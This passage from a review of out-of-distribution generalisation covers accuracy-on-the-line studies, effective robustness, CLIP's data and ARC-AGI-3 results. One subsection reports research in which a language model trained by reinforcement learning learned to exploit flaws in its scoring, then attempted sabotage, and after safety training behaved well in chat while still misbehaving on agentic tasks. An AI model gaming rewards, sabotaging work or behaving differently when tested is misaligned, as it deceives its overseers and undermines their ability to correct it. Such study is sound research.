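| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 score within two points of each other on SNLI and on MNLI. On out-of-distribution data, OPT leads by a wide margin on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by a wider one on PAWS, so someone who used only one of these tests would have chosen a different model depending on which test it was.

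Such comparisons mix several causes, since a larger or better pretrained model may do better on everything. Boglioni and colleagues therefore compared each model with itself at different points in its fine-tuning. At each checkpoint t, they recorded the ID score and the score on every OOD dataset d. They fitted a curve f_d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and kept the difference between the real and predicted scores:

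e_d(t) = OOD score on d at t − f_d(ID score at t)

Suppose checkpoints with 80% ID accuracy usually get 60% on dataset A. A checkpoint that gets 65% is 5 points above its predicted accuracy. If checkpoints that beat the prediction on A also beat it on dataset B, their differences from the predictions correlate positively, and a good result on A is evidence of a good result on B even after accounting for ID accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues call the correlation between these differences the partial correlation between the two datasets.

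They found no general pattern in how results on different OOD datasets correlated. The same pair of datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. A good result on one OOD dataset therefore did not reliably predict a good result on another.

The study covers one type of task, with three runs per setting and very few training examples. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run resemble each other, so strong positive or negative correlations can arise by chance, which may explain some of the disorder. Both model families predate 2025, and Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the models had seen the test data in pretraining. They advise using several OOD datasets before claiming that a model generalises. This advice holds even if the true correlations are more orderly than the measured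 ones, because the accuracies in the table differ so much between datasets.

### Agents that pursue the wrong target

The models discussed so far failed on new data by giving wrong labels. A system that takes actions can also fail by using its skills to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely.

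Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward, and no test on such levels could have shown which one the agent had learned. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

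Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as low reward in the new environment combined with behaviour that still looks directed at a goal. To make the second condition precise, they compare two probabilities for the agent's path τ through the environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the second, p_dev(τ), is its probability under a mixture of devices that follow fixed rules without pursuing anything. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if the reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). An agent that falls into the first pit has failed only in capability. They argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of capability, since a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

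How often an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it learned to seek coins, because an agent heading right will run into many of them by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any tendency to seek coins.

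When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. The levels already differed in layout, but that variety had not helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of the level, which then found coins anywhere. So few exceptions were probably enough partly because reaching the coin always earned the reward, whereas an animal's shape in the earlier example was sometimes misleading.

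The same remedy was less effective in a maze where agents had learned to run to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line that could be anywhere. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, a preference for yellow things and a preference for lines had earned the same reward, so the choice depended on which was easier for the network to learn.

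These were small networks in simple games, and "goal" here describes their behaviour. For example, an agent that ran to the right might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further tests by Langosco and colleagues supported the explanation that it had learned to move right.

### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour in agentic tasks

A related failure has since appeared in a large language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. At the AI company Anthropic, they gave a model information about such exploits and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's training programme. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that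 the training had never rewarded, including attempting sabotage.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training, in which it answered chat-like prompts and received feedback on its answers. Afterwards it behaved well on tests that resembled chat, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. As in the coin game, two different models could look the same. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in conversation would earn the same reward in this training and the same score on a chat-like test. Making the safety training more varied was one of the measures that worked, as it was in the coin game.

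MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately gave their model knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a model would arise in ordinary development. Other experiments have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report some misalignment of this kind outside a company's own training environments. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat and sometimes found new tricks in new environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. Cheating may not spread readily into other misbehaviour, but when it does, a developer who tests only conversations can miss it.

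## The measured relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data

On many pairs of datasets, ID accuracy is a very good guide to accuracy on new data, though the tumour detectors make it look like a poor one. When researchers plot the accuracy of many models on old data against their accuracy on new data, the points often fall close to a single line. Models that do better on the old data also do better on the new data, but the line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, which means that nearly all models do worse on the new data than on the old.

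### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested image classifiers on new data that resembled the old as closely as possible. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals and matched the keywords within each category. Two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select those that showed a given object from grids of 48 candidates. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images.

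Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows a strong and a weak model for each dataset.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best network on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

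On a looser ImageNet score that counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, about the same as the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition. But the order of the models hardly changed, with the best CIFAR-10 network staying first and AlexNet staying 64th on ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues considered chance, tuning to the old test images, and a difference between the old and new images as explanations for the drop. Chance could account for only about one point in either direction on test sets of this size. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images over the years, the later models, which would have been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with 1.69 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet came with 1.11. Tuning could still have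 contributed equally to every model's drop, but the results point to a difference between the old and new images.

A further experiment showed that even a small difference in how test images are selected can change accuracy. It used three ImageNet test sets drawn from the same pool of Flickr photographs. All the images were correctly labelled, and the sets differed only in how often workers had selected the images as matching their labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set, 3.2 points lower on the second, and 2.1 points higher on the third, which used the most frequently selected images. The first set was meant to match the original, and on average 73% of workers had selected its images, against 71% for the original images. However, ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is, so matching the estimates did not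 guarantee images of equal difficulty. The extra difficulty also seems to be particular to the models. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that models most often got wrong as on the old ones.

### The line across thousands of models

Miller and colleagues asked whether the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from methods decades old to recent neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They put both axes on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Plain percentages stop at 100, so a straight line through them cannot continue indefinitely, whereas the probit scale has no upper end. On these axes the relation is

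Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, u is the slope and v the intercept.

The line relating the two accuracies had an R² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on the set that Recht and colleagues built. R² was above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 models on several other collections of photographs, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. The fit was looser on wildlife photographs from new cameras, where R² was 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

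Miller and colleagues tested the effect of scale most directly by training models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Models trained on more data had higher accuracy on both the old and the new test set, but their results stayed on the same line (R² = 0.99). Longer training and changes in model size had the same effect. In this experiment, more data from the original source therefore raised OOD accuracy by about as much as the rise in ID accuracy predicted.

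Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for certain pairs of datasets, the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for every model trained only on the original data by empirical risk minimisation. This is far stronger than anything the theoretical bounds guarantee. Where the conjecture holds, choosing a model is easy, because the one with the best ID accuracy will also be at or near the top on the new data.

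### Effective robustness

If higher ID accuracy brings higher OOD accuracy anyway, a better OOD score is weak evidence that a special technique has made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes out this effect. They first fit a baseline β, which gives the OOD accuracy that a standard model with a given ID accuracy would have. The effective robustness of a model f is then

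ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in is ID accuracy and acc_out is OOD accuracy. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it has a positive ρ.

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on old data and 75% on new, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. An illustrative line with slope 1 and intercept −0.3 on the probit scale, not drawn from any real dataset, predicts new-data accuracy of 70.6% for the first model and 83.7% for the second. Their effective robustness, or actual minus predicted accuracy, is therefore +4.4 and −7.7 points.

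High effective robustness (ρ) does not by itself make a model useful. Miller and colleagues point out that a model can rise above the line by answering at random some of the time. On the illustrative line, a model with 97.7% ID accuracy has 95.5% OOD accuracy. With ten equally common classes, replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers its accuracy to 53.9% ID and 52.8% OOD. The line predicts only 42.0% OOD accuracy for a model with 53.9% ID accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of almost 11 points.

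Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique brings to a given model. The two measures can disagree. In a test on neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Across the 204 ImageNet models in the study, few techniques did well on both measures. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, an approach later used to train models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

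### Two readings of the same line

The illustrative line also shows why people can look at one plot and come away encouraged or worried.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD errors for each ID error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 97.7% | 95.5% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 | 2.6 |

As the model improves, the gap between its ID and OOD accuracy nearly disappears in percentage points. But its OOD errors fall proportionally more slowly than its ID errors, so the ratio of OOD to ID errors rises.

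The rebuilt test sets show both effects. On CIFAR-10, the older method lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy and the best network lost 2.9. But the older method made 1.9 times as many errors on the new images as on the old, while the best network made 2.8 times as many (between about 2.3 and 3.4, allowing for sampling error on the new test set). On ImageNet, the ratio was 1.3 for AlexNet and 1.6 for the network that scored best on the original test.

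The encouraging interpretation is that progress on ordinary test sets carries over to new data, at least on these datasets. Years of work on ImageNet produced models that were also more accurate on images nobody had tuned them for. A developer who tried only to raise the ID score would have raised the OOD score too.

The other reading is that nothing in this process moves a model off the line. A developer who needs 99% accuracy on the new data, and whose models follow the illustrative line, has to reach about 99.6% on the old data. If the developer relied on that ID score, they would expect less than half the failures that actually occur. The shrinking gap in percentage points probably matters more for a photo search engine, while the growing ratio of errors matters more for a system that can tolerate only a fixed number of failures. The last row of the table also goes beyond most of the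 measurements in these studies, since the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had ID accuracies between 21% and 83%.

### Why a line might appear

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they do not claim it is the true explanation. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution. If difficulty in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set is

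Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill, so the two accuracies are linear in each other. The slope depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set, and the intercept on how much harder the second set is. The illustrative line, with a slope of 1 and a negative intercept, would describe a second test set that is harder on average but whose difficulty varies as much as in the first.

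The weakness of this model is that it treats difficulty as one number that is the same for every classifier. A classifier that relies on grass and one that relies on the shape of a cow do not find the same photographs hard. Miller and colleagues use a model that lets classifiers differ in what they rely on. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions, and the centres of the two clouds are at μ and −μ. A classifier draws a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the width σ of the clouds by γ, and then moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

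|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

The left-hand side is a model's distance from a line with slope α/γ. The right-hand side shrinks as d grows because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction a classifier uses. With d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the distance is at most 0.0043 with 95% probability, which corresponds to less than a fifth of a percentage point of accuracy.

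The theorem depends on the shift being unrelated to the models. The relation can fail completely if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A model pretrained on data that contain information about the shift may lie above the line.

Neither theory settles how much of the drop comes from harder images and how much from patterns a model learns that are specific to its training data. Miller and colleagues found evidence of both when they applied networks trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10's categories without training them on CIFAR-10. The networks' training should not have favoured the old CIFAR-10 test set over the new ones. Their accuracies fell on a different line, closer to the line of equal accuracy on old and new images but still below it. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to explain part of the drop, and part of the rest seems to arise because the new images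 are harder for current methods.

### Noise that affects some models more than others

The Gaussian model also predicts a case where the linear relation should fail, which Miller and colleagues then tested. Suppose two classifiers each use a single feature. For the first, the class centres lie 2 units either side of the boundary and the feature has a standard deviation of 1. For the second, the centres lie 0.2 units either side and the standard deviation is 0.1. Both are 97.7% accurate, because their centres are two standard deviations from the boundary. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to every feature, the first classifier's accuracy falls only to 96.3%, while the second's falls to 65.2% because the noise is larger than the small differences it relies on. If the noise is instead proportional to each feature's variation, both classifiers lose the same amount of accuracy.

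Results on real images were similar. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93. Fog gave a nearly perfect line, with an R² of 0.990. A visibly strong change can thus preserve the relation even though plain noise weakens it substantially, and Miller and colleagues had no general way to predict which effect a new shift would have.

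The way the new data is collected can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that the network ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary test set scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with ordinary test accuracy. Two straight segments that meet at ResNet-50 fit these results better than one line.

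### When better models do worse

In the cow-and-camel problem, plotting models' accuracy in the new place against their accuracy on the old source would give a line that slopes downwards. In the earlier example, a rule based on the background scored 95% on the old source and 50% in the new place, and a rule based on shape scored 90% on both. A model that follows the background in only some of the photographs where the cues disagree falls between the two, and it loses eight points in the new place for each point it gains on the old source.

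Many researchers doubted that accuracy on familiar and shifted data could be inversely correlated in real datasets, partly because large studies had not seen it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that those studies looked at too narrow a selection of models. They used the tumour images of Camelyon17 and took ten networks pretrained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 others with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever two classifiers respond to the same small changes in the input.

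For nearly all of the ten networks, further training raised ID accuracy slightly while OOD accuracy fell. Among the more varied models, OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then declined. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the standard models trained for ten passes, the decline was no longer visible, and the results formed a vertical scatter like the one in an earlier large study. A researcher who discards every model without a top ID score will also miss the trade-off, because the discarded models include the ones that do best on OOD data.

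They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets, which included research papers from different years and photographs of land birds and water birds. They also proved that adding a spurious feature to a linear model can lower its in-distribution error while raising its out-of-distribution error.

The Camelyon17 evidence is limited because the standard models differed very little in ID accuracy and the experiment retrained only the last layer. Other methods that use knowledge of how the hospitals differ have also beaten all these models on both ID and OOD accuracy, so the trade-off is not inherent to the task. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often inverse relations occur. They suggest, informally, that it depends on the size of the shift, because most features stay useful under a mild shift and accuracy rises on both datasets together, while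 a larger shift makes more features misleading. They also doubt that more data alone would prevent the problem, because a bias in how the data were collected does not go away as the sample grows.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can reverse the relation. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the label. When they corrupted each label with a probability of one half and the networks fitted every training example, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker with corrupted labels when training stopped before the networks had memorised them all. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, the relation also reversed as the share of wrong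 labels rose.

To fit an example with a wrong label, a model has to find something that sets it apart from similar examples, and irrelevant features serve for this. A small weight on each does little harm on ID data. The harm appears when a shift changes many of them at once. Suppose that a linear classifier puts weights of between τ and M on n irrelevant features, that the shift moves its score the wrong way by at least γ on average per unit of weight, and that σ measures the random variation in the shift of each feature. If C is the highest score of any example on the positive side, and C is no larger than nτγ, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift pushes such an example across the boundary with a probability of at least

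1 − exp(−n(τγ − C/n)²/(2σ²M²))

Suppose every weight is 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. The guaranteed failure rate is then 22% with 50 irrelevant features and 99% with 100. Each feature moves the score by only 0.05 on average, but the movements add up, while the random variation partly cancels out.

Because of this mechanism, more data can lower OOD accuracy. At a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model that memorises them all spreads weight over more irrelevant features. In a linear simulation with label noise, adding data always raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Miller and colleagues, it raised both. The reversal requires several things to go wrong together, and a noise rate of one half is extreme. Still, whether OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy depends on the data and training method,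 so a developer has to check.

### Whether benchmarks with a line can test for shortcuts

Many benchmarks show OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy, which is puzzling if shortcuts are common and harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that those benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would expose a shortcut. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that this trend disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed the trend. They conclude that these datasets are poor tests of robustness to shortcuts, and that the frequent success of plain empirical risk minimisation on them is weak evidence of how it would do on a better test.

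*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes one of their cases, the detection of collapsed lungs in X-rays. If developers test a set of models on X-rays from a second hospital where most patients with the condition already have chest tubes, the models that are best at spotting tubes will score highest at both hospitals. A plot of accuracy at one hospital against accuracy at the other will then show a rising line, even though these models would miss the condition in untreated patients.

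The argument is strongest as a warning about what one can infer from a benchmark. A linear relation between accuracy on this year's satellite images and accuracy on next year's is good evidence about how models will perform on next year's images, whether or not they use shortcuts, and a developer with that task needs no other test. It is weak evidence about a setting where a clue the models rely on stops working. The argument also risks being circular, because if only benchmarks without a linear relation count as proper tests, no benchmark with one could show that shortcuts are harmless. Salaudeen and colleagues partly avoid this by deriving their conditions from the shift itself, and recommend looking for datasets where an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual associations.

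*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a rising line can hide failures within the same dataset. The researchers searched standard OOD test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the OOD test set. For example, suppose a model with higher ID accuracy raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on three fifths of the new images and lowers it from 60% to 45% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 72%, so the plot shows only the improvement.

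In any large test set, a search for images that good models misclassify would find some by chance and others that are simply hard. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the team therefore separated out the most frequently misclassified examples. The team also reports that the images in each group share meaningful features, which would be unlikely if the search had picked them by chance. A hospital that found such a group among its own patients would know where its model needs work, even if the overall score had gone up.

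### What is known for language models

There is less evidence for language models, and it is less consistent. Teney and colleagues reviewed published results and found the same split as for images. On three benchmarks that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, a task known for its shortcuts, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. On question-answering data with milder shifts, the relation was positive. Those results date from 2022 or earlier and concern models much smaller than current ones. More recently, the Stanford HAI article reports that the Stanford team also found spurious correlations in two million public comments on news sites.

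Boglioni and colleagues measured differences between real and predicted OOD scores that resemble ρ, except that the baseline is fitted to checkpoints of one model instead of to many models. Since those differences showed no stable pattern across datasets, a single figure for a language model's effective robustness would be misleading unless it was reported with the dataset used. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) challenge the related assumption that OOD tests for question answering capture the failures that occur in real use. They compare the results of such tests with specific failures already documented.

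All this work relies on a known training set for the task, which gives ID accuracy a clear meaning. A general-purpose language model has no such set, so an evaluator often cannot tell whether a benchmark is ID, OOD or partly memorised. Plotting scores on one benchmark against scores on another may well still show a line, but if both benchmarks resemble the training data, the line does not show how the model would do on data unlike it.

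## What larger models, more varied data and special training methods add

Most of the models in the previous section learned a task from a single dataset. Since 2021, developers have trained models on far broader collections of internet data, and some of these models do much better on shifted data than their ID accuracy would suggest. They are the best evidence that scale improves robustness. But scaling up usually changes several things at once, including model size, the amount and variety of data, and the training method, so the gain could come from any of them.

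### Two large gains

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model released in 2021, on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. Training made the internal representations of an image and its caption more similar, and those of mismatched images and captions less similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck", one for each class, and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot use.

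*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses 6. People do about equally well on the old and new images, so CLIP's 6-point loss is still a shortfall. CLIP also lost substantially less accuracy than ImageNet models on many other shifted test sets, where years of work on training algorithms had brought no comparable gain.

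A more recent gain came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games that its designers meant to be unfamiliar to any model. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by trial and error. People with no prior knowledge solved every game. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

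These scores measure efficiency as well as success. The score on each level is the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divided by the number the model needed, then squared and capped at 100%. A model that solved every level with twice as many actions as that player would score only 25%, so part of the rise may come from models using fewer actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

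Most of the rise came within a few months. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% three months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%.

The software around a model, its harness, can change the score even when the model stays the same. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept this reasoning and summarised older material. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. Its overall score with these settings was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost five times 7.8%, but OpenAI reports a tripling, so the two scores may not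 be directly comparable. Astra reached 99.9% with similar features, but its 62.7% is fairer to compare with the scores from March.

The causes of the rest of the rise are uncertain. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning, and Anthropic did not explain it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

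Preparation for known games can fail to carry over to others. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew, but 0% on one they did not. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that a weakness on unfamiliar tasks can shrink very quickly. They do not isolate the effect of scale, since OpenAI credits Astra's performance to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

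### Which part of CLIP's training helped

Other researchers can analyze CLIP more closely by training smaller models in the same way and changing one thing at a time. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of data, the source of the images, the captions used in training, the phrases used to classify images, and the training objective. CLIP's developers had already found that model size made no difference to its effective robustness, meaning OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts.

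The researchers ruled out the amount of data as the explanation, based on earlier experiments. Taori and colleagues, for example, trained ImageNet models on as little as one thirty-second of the images, and separately on fewer classes. These reductions changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to the photo site Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. This text named the object in the picture in 94% of cases. They trained one group of models on the images and text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from the original CLIP's text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

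Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping a broad source of images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. They took a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same picture, and trained it to classify 11% of the photographs, with labels they found by searching the captions for class names. The table compares this classifier with a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions.

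| Model trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust by this measure than models trained on ImageNet. The other two possible causes did not explain the gain either. More than a hundred variations in the phrases used to classify images raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, just as answering at random does. Training objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effect when the training images came from ImageNet.

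Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause of the gains in robustness. Their experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters and that captions help only indirectly, by letting developers gather varied images without labelling each one. They are less direct evidence that variety is the crucial property, because YFCC and ImageNet also differ in other ways.

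The amount of data may also matter when the data come from a new source. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took networks trained on random fractions of JFT, a large image collection internal to Google, and trained them further on CIFAR-10. The highest effective robustness each network reached during this further training rose with the size of the fraction, then levelled off. But a large outside source does not always improve robustness. Taori and colleagues found that a network trained on the 300 million images of JFT had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, compared with 1.5 points for a network trained on a billion Instagram images and 2.1 points for one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes.

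### Whether ImageNet is the right test for CLIP

A model trained on web images can rise above the ImageNet line simply because ImageNet is not its in-distribution test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when in-distribution accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it was measured on held-out YFCC photographs. Each group looked robust when the test came from the other group's training distribution, because its score on that test was low relative to its accuracy on shifted data.

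Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID scores, one for each source of training data:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁·logit(ID accuracy 1) + w₂·logit(ID accuracy 2) + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% much as the probit does, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted numbers. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.5. The predicted OOD accuracy is then 46% for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 40% on web photographs, and 48% for a model that scores 55% and 65%. If both perform as predicted, neither has any effective robustness. But someone who looked only at the ImageNet scores would think the second model far more robust, because it does about as well as the first on shifted data despite scoring 20 points lower on ImageNet.

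The researchers trained small CLIP models on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet or on a mixture of the two. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, over four shifted test sets.

| Training data | Models | One ID test (ImageNet) | Two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
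| ImageNet and LAION | 56 | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| LAION | 14 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

In a separate comparison with YFCC, the average for the web-trained models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points.

On artistic renditions of objects, adding a second predictor raised the share of variation that the LAION fit explained from 22% to 98%. Any second predictor would improve the fit somewhat, but an irrelevant one would improve it far less across 107 models. The formula also worked fairly well for models not used in the fit. For LAION-trained models from OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on the renditions.

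The method requires knowing each model's training data, so Shi and colleagues could not apply it to OpenAI's own CLIP, whose data are private. It also assumes that the two ID sources are closer to each other than to the shifted test sets. The shifted test sets may also be more familiar to some models than to others. A collection of web images may contain many sketches and paintings, and a test set of sketches would then be hardly out of distribution for a model trained on that collection.

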